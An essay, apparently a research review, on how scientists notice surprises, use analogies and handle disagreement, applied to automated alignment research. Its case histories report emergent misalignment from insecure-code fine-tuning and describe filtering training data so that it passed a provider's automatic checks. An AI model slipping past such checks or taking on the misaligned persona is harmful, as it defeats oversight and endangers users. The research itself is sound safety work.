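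Dunbar tested this directly with a simulated gene laboratory in a study published in 1993, which Sieck summarises in *A Scientific Reasoning Strategy to Make Everyday Discoveries*. Students ran experiments on a computer to find out how certain genes work. Dunbar gave them the hypothesis that Jacques Monod and François Jacob had started with in their own research on the question. It explained some of the data but was wrong, and the students soon got results that contradicted it. Some students kept looking for evidence to support it, and none of them found the real mechanism. Others made explaining the surprising results their new goal, and they tended to find the mechanism.

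This experiment provides better evidence than any recording can that pursuing a surprise helps, because all the students had the same problem and starting hypothesis, and Dunbar knew the right answer. But the students in Sieck's account chose their own goals, so those who pursued the surprise may have been better at reasoning in general. An experimenter would have to assign the goals at random to rule this out.

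The experiments seem to conflict with the recordings, since many students in the experiments neglected contrary evidence and the recorded scientists seldom did. The difference could come from the people or from the task, and Trickett and colleagues cite two studies that help to separate these explanations. Mahoney and DeMonbreun reported in 1977 that scientists also showed confirmation bias on an abstract task. In 2000, Alberdi, Sleeman and Korpi asked botanists to sort plants into categories and included some that did not fit. The botanists noticed these plants and tried to explain them. Scientific training alone therefore does not seem to make people pursue surprises. They do so when they know the subject well enough to see what is odd and what might explain it. If the same is true of AI agents, an agent's score on an abstract puzzle would be a poor guide to how it treats an odd result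 in an alignment experiment.

Holding on to a hypothesis can also be sensible. Gorman found in 1986 that looking for confirmation is useful when some of the data may be wrong. Penner and Klahr found in 1996 that people they had warned about faulty data repeated the suspicious experiments, and Dunbar's biologists did the same in their laboratories.

### Analogies among the Mars rover scientists

NASA's Mars Exploration Rover mission landed two rovers on opposite sides of the planet to look for signs of past water. More than 100 scientists worked on it, and within the first 90 Martian days they had conclusive evidence that liquid water once existed there. Researchers placed cameras above the shared screens in the scientists' work area and later transcribed 11 hours and 25 minutes of informal talk, containing 114 conversations among two to ten people each. Several papers analyse these same hours,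 so they are not independent evidence as studies of separate samples would be.

Analogies tended to follow moments of doubt, according to Chan, Paletz and Schunn (2012), in *Analogy as a strategy for supporting complex problem solving under uncertainty*. They found 94 analogies, 72% of which were near, meaning that they came from the mission itself or from geology or atmospheric science. To measure uncertainty, coders looked for words such as "maybe" and "I guess" and checked from the context that the speaker really was unsure. Chan and colleagues then divided the talk into blocks of ten utterances (roughly, clauses) and estimated the probability p that a block contained an analogy from the number u of uncertain utterances in the block before:

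log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.99 + 0.24u

Each additional uncertain utterance multiplies the odds of an analogy by 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.49). The predicted probability of an analogy is about 5% after a block with no uncertain utterances and about 12% after a block with four. The effect is real but small, since uncertainty accounted for only about 2% of the variation in whether an analogy followed.

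The analogies usually narrowed the possibilities but didn't settle the question. In one conversation, scientists wondered whether a coating on some Martian rocks was desert varnish, a film that forms on exposed rocks in dry places on Earth. According to one theory, the varnish needs dew to form. A scientist recalled that the earlier Viking mission had detected frost on Mars, which might play the same role as dew, and a colleague called this "not implausible". They then discussed other explanations, such as acid fog.

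Uncertainty was above normal before and during such analogies and close to normal afterwards. Chan and colleagues suggest that analogies help people deal with uncertainty, but the drop from before to after was small and not statistically significant. Moments of high uncertainty also pass on their own. To show that analogies speed this up, a study would have to compare moments when someone drew an analogy with equally uncertain moments when nobody did. Chan and colleagues leave open whether the scientists succeeded because of their analogies or in spite of them.

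More than a quarter of the analogies on the Mars mission were distant, against two of the 99 in Dunbar's laboratories. Part of the difference arises because the Mars coders counted comparisons that only described something, such as likening a striped rock to an Oreo cookie, whereas Dunbar left out mere statements of resemblance. But Paletz, Schunn and Kim (2013), in *The interplay of conflict and analogy in multidisciplinary teams*, classed half of the distant analogies as part of an attempt to solve or explain a problem. One scientist compared a plan for the rover's instruments to a game of chess, because the order of moves matters in both. So working scientists do sometimes reason with distant analogies, at least when planning.

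Recordings of psychologists agree more closely with Dunbar's results. Saner and Schunn (1999), in *Analogies Out of the Blue*, compared five meetings of two research groups with three colloquia at which established researchers presented finished work. They found 67 analogies, and about 80% in each setting came from within psychology. Speakers at the colloquia used 71% of the analogies from outside psychology in their reasoning, while people at the group meetings only mentioned such analogies in passing. The percentages imply about seven outside analogies in each setting, so the comparison is between five out of seven and none out of seven. The difference supports Dunbar's suspicion that scientists often add distant analogies after a discovery, to explain it. But the two settings involved different speakers and projects. A better test would follow the same project from its first meeting to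 the final talk.

### Analogies in experiments

Saner and Schunn describe a 1983 experiment in which Gick and Holyoak had participants read how a general got a large army across several bridges by dividing it. The participants then failed to see that the same idea would solve a medical problem, in which a doctor can destroy a tumour by aiming several weak rays at it from different directions. Other researchers have replicated this result many times. If people miss an analogy between two short texts, it is hard to see how scientists find analogies during their research.

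Dunbar and Blanchette then studied the question in the laboratory and found that people used structural similarities (shared relations between the parts of two cases) more when they had to produce their own analogies and when the scenarios were complex. A likely reason is that people who choose their own comparison can pick a case they already understand well. In the usual experiment, the experimenter chooses both cases, and the participant may remember the first simply as a story about an army. On this account, the recordings and the experiments do not contradict each other, because people were doing different tasks in each. If so, testing whether an AI model can spot a connection between two given texts would also not show how well it finds its own comparisons.

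None of this shows that analogies improve research. The most direct evidence that analogies help comes from engineering design, and it favours distant analogies, which Dunbar's biologists hardly used. According to Paletz and colleagues, one experiment in 2002 found that designs were more original when designers drew on several fields, and another in 2011 found benefits from giving engineers distant examples. People may rarely think of a helpful distant case but be able to use one they are given. If so, a language model could suggest distant cases that research groups now mostly go without. But an original explanation of a model's behaviour can still be wrong.

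### What follows a disagreement

Coders also marked brief disagreements in the Mars recordings, using a scheme from Paletz, Schunn and Kim's *Intragroup Conflict Under the Microscope*. A speaker had to contradict something said earlier in the conversation, and a controversial statement alone did not count. The coders found 121 disagreements, half of them no longer than three utterances. Only 24% involved irritation or another negative emotion. The scientists settled about half of the disagreements within the next 25 utterances, or roughly a minute.

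Analogies sometimes set off these disagreements. Paletz and colleagues found that in the 25 utterances after an analogy with something from the mission itself, the odds of a disagreement were about three times as high as otherwise (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.3). Analogies with other parts of the discipline or with outside subjects had no such effect. The researchers think everyone on the team knew the mission well enough to contest a comparison with it, but may have deferred to the experts on other subjects. The result rests on only 11 disagreements, and just five of them were objections to the analogy, including one in which a scientist denied having come to work late.

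Disagreement can also make people less certain. Paletz, Chan and Schunn (2016), in *Uncovering Uncertainty through Disagreement*, counted uncertain utterances after each disagreement in the same recordings. The rate was 13% higher than usual, but the confidence interval ran from 2% lower to 31% higher, so there may have been no effect. Uncertainty rose more clearly after disagreements about what the rovers should do and, in the first 50 days, after disagreements about science. In one case, a scientist argued firmly for a plan of instrument readings but began to express doubts about it after someone objected. Disagreements about matters such as scheduling had no clear effect.

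Uncertain talk is unlikely to have produced this pattern, because it was followed by fewer disagreements. The results by topic rest on only 47 stretches of talk containing a disagreement about planning and 25 containing one about science. Still, they fit Dunbar's observation that scientists rethink a result when colleagues challenge their interpretation. They don't show whether the extra doubt led to better decisions.

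*The dynamics of micro-conflicts and uncertainty in successful and unsuccessful design teams* (Paletz, Chan and Schunn, 2017) examined how disagreement relates to success in teams of engineering students. Each team spent a semester developing a product, such as a solar water heater, and an instructor scored how well the product met its requirements. The researchers analysed 30 hours of conversations from 10 high-scoring teams and 11 low-scoring ones.

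The successful teams disagreed about as often as the unsuccessful ones and were no better at settling disagreements quickly. About half a minute to a minute after a disagreement, uncertainty was 15% lower than otherwise in successful teams and 9% higher in unsuccessful ones. Neither change is statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them is. The ratio of the two effects is 0.85 / 1.09 = 0.78, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.95.

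This suggests that the amount of disagreement matters less than what a team can do with it. But handling disagreement well may not be what made the products better, since a team that knows more engineering will probably both build a better product and resolve doubts faster. A rise in uncertainty is also not always a bad sign. On the Mars mission, which was a great success, uncertainty rose after disagreements about planning. The scientists were facing questions nobody knew the answer to, so it was reasonable for them to become less certain when they couldn't yet answer an objection.

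Disagreement looks less helpful in larger surveys. Paletz and colleagues mention a 2003 meta-analysis by De Dreu and Weingart, in which teams that reported more conflict performed worse, even when the conflict was about the work itself. Team members filled in these surveys from memory, and they probably remembered long quarrels better than brief disagreements. The surveys and the recordings may therefore measure different kinds of conflict.

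### Sincere and assigned dissent

Experiments can separate the effect of an objection from the effect of having the kind of colleague who objects, which recordings cannot do, because the experimenter decides who disagrees and how. In a 1996 study by Nemeth and Rogers, which Paletz and colleagues cite, people searched more widely for information after a minority disagreed with them. When a majority disagreed with them, they searched mainly for information that supported the majority.

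In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and other colleagues compared people who sincerely held a minority view with devil's advocates, who had been told to argue for one. Sincere dissent led the other participants to produce more and better ideas, while devil's advocates tended to make people think of more arguments for what they already believed. A plausible explanation is that listeners feel free to discount an objection when they know the speaker was told to make it.

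This is a warning for research groups that plan to instruct an AI agent to criticise their results, and perhaps for debates between AI models where developers assign the sides. But the experiments measured how people think during a short discussion, and much of what a critic contributes to research does not depend on sincerity. For example, anyone can check an assigned critic's claim that an experiment has no control condition.

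## Ethnographies of laboratories and what published papers leave out

Most of the recordings and experiments described so far cover an hour or two of a scientist's work. In the mid-1970s, sociologists and philosophers began spending months or years in laboratories, watching the daily work as an anthropologist would watch life in a village. These studies are called ethnographies. An observer who stays that long can compare what scientists did with what they later published, and the two differ a good deal. This matters for automation because language models learn much of what they learn about research from published papers.

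### How a conjecture becomes a fact

Starting in 1975, the French philosopher Bruno Latour spent two years in a laboratory that studied brain hormones at the Salk Institute in California. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), he and the sociologist Steve Woolgar calculate that 25 people there spent about $1.5 million a year to produce some forty papers.

At first Latour could not understand the papers. When he asked the scientists what the findings meant, they repeated them in nearly the same words. So he sorted the papers' statements into five types by how certain they sounded. The table illustrates each type with made-up sentences about thyrotropin releasing factor (TRF), a brain hormone that makes the pituitary gland release another hormone. The head of the laboratory, Roger Guillemin, shared the 1977 Nobel Prize for work on TRF.

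| Type | Where it usually appears | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Conjecture | Ends of papers, private conversation | Perhaps TRF is a peptide (a short chain of amino acids). |
| 2. Tentative claim | Drafts and research papers | Some evidence suggests that TRF is a peptide, but more tests are needed. |
| 3. Attributed claim | Review articles | One laboratory has reported that TRF is a peptide. |
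| 4. Plain assertion | Textbooks | TRF is a peptide. |
| 5. Assumption | Rarely stated, except to newcomers | A researcher uses synthetic TRF in an experiment on something else. |

Latour and Woolgar call the qualifying words "modalities". A statement comes closer to being an accepted fact as writers drop them, but it can also become less accepted again. In one exchange Latour noted down, a scientist asked whether anyone had found that tumour cells produce a certain substance. A colleague had read this in conference abstracts, where it was "presented as a well-known fact". The first scientist asked about the evidence. The colleague was not sure anyone had tested it directly, and the first scientist suggested trying it in the following Monday's tests.

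Scientists could not work if they had to restate the evidence for everything they rely on. But someone who reads a claim without its evidence cannot tell how good that evidence was. This could cause trouble for automated alignment research, where the safety assessment of each generation of agents depends on earlier ones. Suppose researchers find that a test probably detects scheming in small models. Two generations later, agents might rely on the test as if it had been shown to work on models of any size.

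### Working with what is at hand

In *The Scientist as an Analogical Reasoner*, Karin Knorr (later Knorr-Cetina) describes a year she spent with a group in Berkeley that studied plant proteins. Much of the work she saw was opportunistic. One scientist needed large amounts of protein to feed to rats, but the usual method of extracting it with heat used a lot of energy and damaged the protein. The scientist happened to read that ferric chloride removes protein from waste water, and tried it on the plants. It worked, and producing protein became a research topic in its own right.

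Another idea came from a remark over lunch that a protein sample looked like sand. Many researchers believed that protein of this kind merely diluted the mixtures they added it to. If so, sand should have the same effect. Within three hours, one of the scientists had found pure sand and run a rough comparison. The sand behaved differently from the protein, which counted against the dilution theory and eventually led to a new one.

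Knorr argues that an analogy gives scientists a partly finished solution. It has already worked in a similar case, and it often comes with a method, equipment and people to ask. That makes it a fairly safe choice, which is what the scientists she interviewed wanted. One biochemist explained his success by saying, "I work on things that aren't too unlikely to work out." Knorr considers analogy a conservative force because it extends accepted knowledge to new cases. Her account may help explain why the biologists Dunbar recorded drew nearly all their analogies from within biology.

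The same kind of reasoning also led the group astray. Before ferric chloride, they had pursued phosphoric acid, which had worked in another biochemical setting but was awkward to use on a large scale. Later, just before a big experiment, they ran out of a chemical for purifying the protein and switched to a substitute that a colleague had used before. They spent weeks on it and called the results the best so far, until an analysis of the protein's composition convinced them that the success was an artefact. They eventually replaced ferric chloride with citric acid, an idea from a report on work with soft drinks.

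People who study analogy by starting from famous discoveries never count such cases. Knorr argues that an analogy explains where an idea came from but not why it succeeded. She also warns that detailed studies like hers are not a solid basis for generalisation.

### The dispute over whether scientists construct facts

The ethnographers drew philosophical conclusions that go well beyond these observations. Latour and Woolgar hold that scientists' own work produces what they take to be "out there", and that scientists forget this. The philosopher James Robert Brown, in *Latour's Prosaic Science*, attacks this as anti-realism, the view that facts do not exist independently of us. Jonas Salk, who wrote the introduction to *Laboratory Life*, praised the close observation but said that many details of his own work did not fit the book's picture.

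One can accept the observations without accepting the philosophy. Writers often drop a qualifier because the evidence has become stronger. If chemists synthesise a molecule and it acts like the natural hormone, they have reason to believe they have the right structure, however anyone words the result.

Knorr makes the related claim that scientists make such ideas work more than they test them against data. Her own case of the substitute chemical counts against a strong version of this claim. The group wanted the chemical to work and spent weeks on it, but gave it up because of a measurement. Only the ethnographers' observations matter for the question of what AI models can learn from papers. A realist, who thinks scientists discover facts, can still agree that their papers contain little about how they did it.

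### Building a laser from written instructions

The best evidence that papers leave out something essential comes from a case with a clear test of success. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how the design spread to Britain. He found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories involved.

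Several people he spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, and none had got one to work. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people who had a working laser, or exchanged staff with them. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed, and the builders had to go back with more questions.

Papers left out details partly because of secrecy. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory said that an article always showed that you had done something but never enabled anyone else to do it. Laboratories that feared competition would answer a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing more.

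Often, though, the experts did not know which details mattered. In a Physics Today *Q&A*, Collins described one case. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from it to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance (roughly, its resistance to a sudden change in current) stopped the laser from working. People who had visited another laboratory built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. In another case, a laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One group could not make the electrodes and may have lost six months and £2,000. Another filed them roughly to shape, and an American group successfully used pieces of aluminium banister rail.

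Collins interprets this as tacit knowledge, which is know-how that practitioners do not or cannot write down. He argues that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to state in full. He gives the example of the symbol *x* in algebra, which people learn to use correctly even though nobody could list every rule for when two uses of it mean the same thing.

Anyone can state the length of a lead once they know that it matters, so the laser does not show that such knowledge is impossible to write down. A later article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. One American laboratory planned to build a laser from this article, but phoned the authors first and changed the electrode material as a result. Collins did not yet know whether that attempt would succeed, and he accepted that someone might one day build a working laser from published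 sources alone.

His algebra example is also less of a problem for language models than it may seem, because a model learns to use *x* from many examples, without anyone stating the rules, much as a child learns a language. The model could not have learned about the lead this way, because the examples did not mention it.

### Criticism and rank

The head of a laboratory often has to judge work that they could not do themselves. In 1996 and 1997, Jason Owen-Smith spent 11 months in a neuroscience laboratory that studied the sense of smell in a species of moth. Its researchers came from nine disciplines, and the director could not keep up with all nine or repeat the researchers' experiments. In *Managing Laboratory Work through Skepticism* (2001), Owen-Smith argues that the director controlled quality mainly by questioning people at weekly meetings and seeing how well they defended their results.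 People who review the work of AI agents will be in a similar position.

Owen-Smith counted 249 exchanges at these meetings in which someone criticised a scientific claim or told the presenter what to do about it. A higher-ranking scientist challenged a lower-ranking one in 162 of them, the reverse happened in 39, and the other 48 were between people of similar standing. The imbalance is partly because the director no longer did experiments or gave formal presentations, and so had no results to defend.

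Two exchanges suggest that rank also affected the outcome. The director's deputy was supervising a student who used a new dye, dextrane, to trace nerve connections. The director suggested going back to the standard dye, cobalt. The deputy replied that cobalt took about six days and that the student's work was extending earlier results. The work with dextrane continued, although it had not yet succeeded. Several weeks later, a graduate student defended her own use of dextrane by saying it saved days. The director insisted that they knew how cobalt behaved and did not know whether dextrane leaked, and the student soon switched to cobalt.

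The two projects may have asked different questions, so rank need not be the whole explanation. Owen-Smith concludes more generally that the group judged work by what it expected of the person who did it rather than by the work itself. To show this, he would have needed an independent measure of quality, because senior scientists may have made fewer mistakes. In any case, a paper on the graduate student's results would probably list cobalt among the methods and omit the argument.

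Outsiders can also misjudge how much insiders trust published results. Peterson (2016) observed three laboratories that study infants and toddlers, and found that researchers used practices that push results towards statistical significance and so produce more false positives. The researchers compensated by judging each finding against several other lines of evidence. A model trained on the journals learns from the exaggerated findings, but its training data may not include the conversations in which experts discount them.

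### Imagination in two systems biology laboratories

Researchers leave some of their habits out of papers because they don't think of them as part of the method. For *Everyday Scientific Imagination*, Stuart (2019) studied two collaborating laboratories, one that built computer models of cells and one that did experiments on cells. He observed about 20 hours of meetings and other gatherings and interviewed five people at different stages of their careers.

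The senior scientists valued imagination more. A second-year graduate student distrusted it because people can imagine anything, and said she would rather prove things. Both laboratory heads thought it was important, for instance for generating hypotheses or finding ways to do what the available tools could not. By contrast, all five agreed almost completely about the role of mathematics and humour. But with only one or two people at each career stage, personality could explain the difference over imagination as well as seniority does.

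Stuart also noticed an unwritten rule, which the scientists confirmed. They used imagination only on very specific problems, and only when other methods had failed. When a problem was broad, they first asked which models existed, what data those models explained and whom they could consult. In one case, a student added a newly discovered feature to his model, which then produced infinitely long chains of a molecule. He imagined possible causes, then took the problem to the group and finally to an outside expert.

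Stuart says senior scientists sometimes break this rule, and should, by using imagination on broader questions. He thinks training first leads students away from imagination and that they return to it later in their careers. If he is right, students absorb the rule by working with others, and a model would have to infer it from papers whose authors hardly ever mention it.

### What this implies for models trained on papers

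A critic of automation could combine these studies into an argument:

1. Language models learn about research mostly from finished papers and textbooks.
2. The people who write these leave out most failed attempts, much of the practical skill and nearly all the disagreements within the laboratory.
3. Doing research well requires some of what they leave out.
4. Research agents built on these models will therefore lack something that human researchers pick up by working in a laboratory.

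There is good evidence for the second premise, although papers do not leave out everything. The Berkeley group published the results of one inferior method in a comparison with others. Omissions can also be unintentional, because scientists forget how they reached a result, as the postdoctoral researcher in Dunbar's study did. The third premise is well supported for the TEA laser, where the missing details decided whether the device worked. It is less certain for quarrels and failed attempts, because the ethnographers did not compare researchers who knew about them with researchers who did not.

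The first premise is the weakest. Developers also train models on code and online discussions, and let them attempt tasks and learn from the outcome. A model that has run thousands of experiments can acquire know-how that no paper contains, as the British laboratories did when they got their lasers to work. What it learns this way depends on the tasks. An agent that can see whether its code runs will get better at writing code that runs, but it can't see in the same way whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

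### Code, forums and the logs of agents

Computational research leaves a fuller record than laser building did. Anyone who runs another team's code on the same data copies every setting in it, including those whose importance the team never recognised. The British physicists would likewise have had leads of the right length if they had received the Canadian laser itself. Much alignment research is computational, so Collins's result probably applies less to it than to laboratory physics. One could check this by asking agents to reproduce alignment experiments from the paper alone and then from the paper with its code.

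However, published code normally contains the method that worked, without the earlier attempts or the reasons for abandoning them. If the Berkeley group had been writing code, their repository might have contained the method using citric acid and no record of phosphoric acid.

Alignment researchers also put more of their arguments in writing than most biologists do. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine how people concerned about catastrophic risks from AI produce and spread knowledge in four settings: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In their account, building a community and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and shared moral convictions are closely connected to claims about AI.

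A model trained on the forums will have read many conjectures and objections of the kind that biologists mostly voice in private. It may also have absorbed the community's assumptions. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths by doing so.

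Even this written record seems to understate disagreement. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more opposition to the standard views than the interviewer had expected, and a field more divided than outsiders might think. These studies cover little of how alignment researchers work from day to day. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, has announced research by Ahmed and others on how people in alignment work, and UC Santa Cruz (2025) announced a talk with early findings from another set of interviews.

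AI agents could leave a far better record than any of these people. One of the students in Stuart's study struggled to find out why his experiments failed, because his notes contained the same mistakes as his work. He might prepare the wrong solution and write down that he had prepared the right one. An agent's log can include the exact command it ran and the resulting error, whatever the agent believed it was doing. Developers can also keep the logs of failed runs, which human laboratories have rarely documented so completely, and let later agents search them or learn from them.

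Even when an agent's written reasoning is accurate, its logs can be too long for anyone to read, and nobody may recognise which one of thousands of settings mattered. If an agent works alone and nobody questions its interpretation, a complete log of the experiment will still lack the objection that a colleague would have raised.

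## How some alignment findings were made, and how far alignment work resembles laboratory biology

Nobody seems to have taped an alignment team's meetings for a year, as Dunbar did with molecular biologists. The closest substitute is alignment researchers' own accounts of how they came across their findings. In four cases, all from empirical work on language models, these accounts are detailed enough to compare with what Dunbar saw.

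### Emergent misalignment (2025)

In 2024, researchers at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, were studying whether language models can describe habits they picked up in training. They fine-tuned models, or trained them further on a small set of examples, and then asked the models about themselves. A model fine-tuned on risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $50, described its decisions as "bold", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

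The team also wanted to know whether a model trained to write insecure code would say that it writes insecure code. That experiment had failed because OpenAI's automatic checks rejected the training file. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley describes how he returned to the experiment after the team had submitted its paper to a conference. He removed examples that looked suspicious, had GPT-4o rate how suspicious the others would look to a layman, and searched for the cut-off that kept the most examples while passing the checks.

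The fine-tuned model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100, which was consistent with what the team had seen with risky choices. Betley also asked it how aligned it was with human values, though the experiment was about code and he does not know why he asked. The model rated itself 40 out of 100, and Betley was surprised at how far its answers fell below the original model's. When he told Anna Sztyber-Betley, his wife and co-author, she suggested asking for a napalm recipe to see whether the model really was misaligned. The model refused to give one. They then asked it about humans and AIs, and after some attempts it gave a clearly misaligned answer.

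The refusal could easily have ended the inquiry. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) later reported that models fine-tuned on insecure code typically still refuse openly harmful requests but misbehave in many other situations. Sztyber-Betley's suggestion still helped, because it shifted attention from the model's descriptions of itself to its behavior.

Betley thinks the team was very lucky. With 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, the effect is very weak. Even with all 6,000, the final wording of the question about humans and AIs gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. At that rate, the probability of seeing at least one such answer in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten attempts and 90% for 45. Betley no longer remembers the wording he first used, but he is sure he did not ask a hundred times.

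Comparing datasets soon narrowed down the cause. Owain Evans, the director of Truthful AI, says in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, that the misalignment disappeared when the training code was secure. It also mostly disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for example for a computer security class. The misalignment therefore seems to come from examples in which the model gives insecure code to an unsuspecting user.

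The paper came out in February 2025, and by June researchers at OpenAI had a partial explanation. They compared a model's internal features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, looking for those whose activity had increased most. Several of these features corresponded to misaligned "personas", or characters, and were causally linked to the behaviour, as OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes. More than a year later, Evans said there was still no full explanation.

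### Anomalous tokens (2023)

Language models process text in pieces called tokens and represent each one as a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were sorting these points into clusters for a project on generating prompts. They expected the token nearest the centre of a cluster to be related to the cluster's meaning, but the same few strange strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", kept turning up instead (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*).

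At first they attributed part of this to the oddities of 768-dimensional space. They then guessed, wrongly, that the strange tokens were the ones closest to the origin. Their next guess was that the strange tokens were the ones closest to the centre of all 50,257 tokens. *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, a follow-up by Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), reports that this last guess held for two models, but that in a third the strange tokens were as far from the centre as possible.

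A web search turned up nothing useful about the strings, so the researchers asked ChatGPT about them. The bigger surprise was that it treated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary and, after further filtering, found 133 that were "truly weird". The model responded to some of these with evasions or insults.

Their first post already contained the main idea of the explanation. OpenAI had built the vocabulary from web text that included game logs and the back ends of online shops, but trained the models on more carefully selected text, so the models had hardly ever seen some of the tokens. Readers supplied other parts of the explanation. One pointed out that in high-dimensional spaces, a few points tend to be near neighbours of very many others. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces several of the tokens to the usernames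 of people who posted ever larger numbers on a Reddit counting forum.

In May 2024 there was still no systematic way to find such tokens, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) set out to provide one. That September, another researcher traced almost every token on Rumbelow and Watkins's list to its source within a few days, as reported in *A new class of glitch tokens*.

### A bump in a training curve (2022)

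A language model usually predicts the later words of a text better than the early ones because it has more preceding text to use. Researchers call this in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) includes a short account, in its statement of who did what, of how a team at Anthropic connected in-context learning to a particular mechanism. Chris Olah noticed a bump in the loss (the prediction error) of a small two-layer model during training. He had the idea of checking which predictions changed most over the bump, and made the connection to in-context learning. Catherine Olsson then did most of the work, including many rounds of experiments that the paper leaves out. The statement does not include what Olah had expected to see.

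The comparison that helped was with the group's own earlier work. In small models they had found "induction heads", components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely. The researchers measured in-context learning as

score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

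and found that the score improved abruptly during the bump, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the models' design so that the bump came at a different point in training, the induction heads and the improvement moved with it. They also removed attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all, and considered whether a scheduled change in the training settings could have caused the bump.

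Olsson and colleagues invited comments from outside researchers who were studying induction heads, and printed two replications with the paper. They considered the evidence strong for the smallest models but only correlational for large ones. They listed unresolved surprises under "Unexplained Curiosities", including that a tiny model and one with 13 billion parameters had nearly the same score. Two years later, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues wrote in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) that relatively little was known about how these heads emerge.

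### Goblins (2026)

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The increase did not seem especially alarming, and its cause remained unknown for months.

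With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase in mentions of goblins. This time OpenAI compared groups of users and found that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Responses with the setting therefore mentioned goblins roughly 80 times as often as those without it, which was evidence against the idea that the model was following a general internet trend. OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs on the same tasks that did not. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. The creature words had also spread to responses without the setting.

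OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the same habit of putting goblins in metaphors. That habit does little harm, but if the same delay occurred with a more harmful behaviour, the next model could inherit it before anyone knew the cause.

### Findings that nobody made

These cases are weak evidence of how often noticing a surprise leads to a discovery, because researchers write up the surprises that turned out to matter, and anomalies that nobody noticed go unrecorded. Betley similarly wonders how many people have come very close to something interesting and missed it.

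Occasionally, researchers later discover a problem that had been missed. AI companies train some "helpful-only" models to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure what a model could do without safeguards. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found emergent misalignment in some existing helpful-only models. According to Evans, Anthropic had been using such models internally without realising that they were somewhat misaligned.

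Luck may also be less important than Betley suggests. His group found another result by accident when it fine-tuned a model on about 200 outdated bird names. The model began to act as if it lived in the 19th century, and named the electric telegraph as a recent invention. A group that has two such accidents may be unusually good at asking stray questions, or such surprises may be common and other groups overlook them.

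The accounts probably also leave out some of the reasoning, as the recollections of Dunbar's postdoctoral researcher did, so there may have been more arguments than these histories record. A result can look obvious in hindsight, so Truthful AI asked people to predict the result of the insecure-code experiment before telling them what had happened, and they did not expect it.

### Likenesses to laboratory biology

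The critic's second premise was that alignment research needs what laboratory practices supply. The four histories support this best for the practice of attending to surprises, since each finding began with something odd that a researcher could have ignored. Surprises also seem frequent in alignment research, although nobody appears to have counted them as Dunbar and his colleagues did. Evans, for example, mentions that training a model on wrong answers to maths questions can make it misaligned, and that training it to recommend notoriously bad films has a similar but weaker effect.

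In three of the cases, someone other than the first observer also advanced the work, by proposing a test, explaining a geometrical effect in a comment or asking for a word to be counted. These contributions were more like helpful questions than like the challenges Dunbar recorded in the HIV laboratory, so they are clearer evidence for the value of colleagues than for the value of dissent.

The methods also resemble those of biology. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, called the study of what happens inside models "very much a biological type of analysis", according to Futurism, which cites MIT Technology Review. Olsson and colleagues compare removing an attention head to knocking out a gene. They also compare their field to neuroscience and particle physics, but nothing in the paper shows that these distant analogies led to the discovery. The analogies may have served mainly to explain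 the work, as Dunbar suspected most distant analogies do.

Comparisons between models play much the same role as the comparisons between organisms that Dunbar described. Olsson and colleagues note that if every species had a completely unrelated anatomy, there would be little reason to study more than a few. Outside researchers did find induction heads in other models, so a finding from one model can hold in others. This doesn't always happen, since the anomalous tokens occupied opposite positions in different models, and insecure code caused much less misalignment in weaker models. A research agent would need little imagination to make such comparisons, and it could test many of them by running the same script on another model.

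### Faster experiments and exact repetition

Many alignment experiments take minutes or hours. Olsson and colleagues could often use spare computing capacity to test the effects of removing attention heads, and Betley preferred OpenAI's models partly because the company's fine-tuning service let him revise experiments quickly. Researchers who work at this speed have less need to choose carefully which surprising results to pursue, or to rely on analogies to choose experiments. They can also settle many objections by running another experiment instead of arguing.

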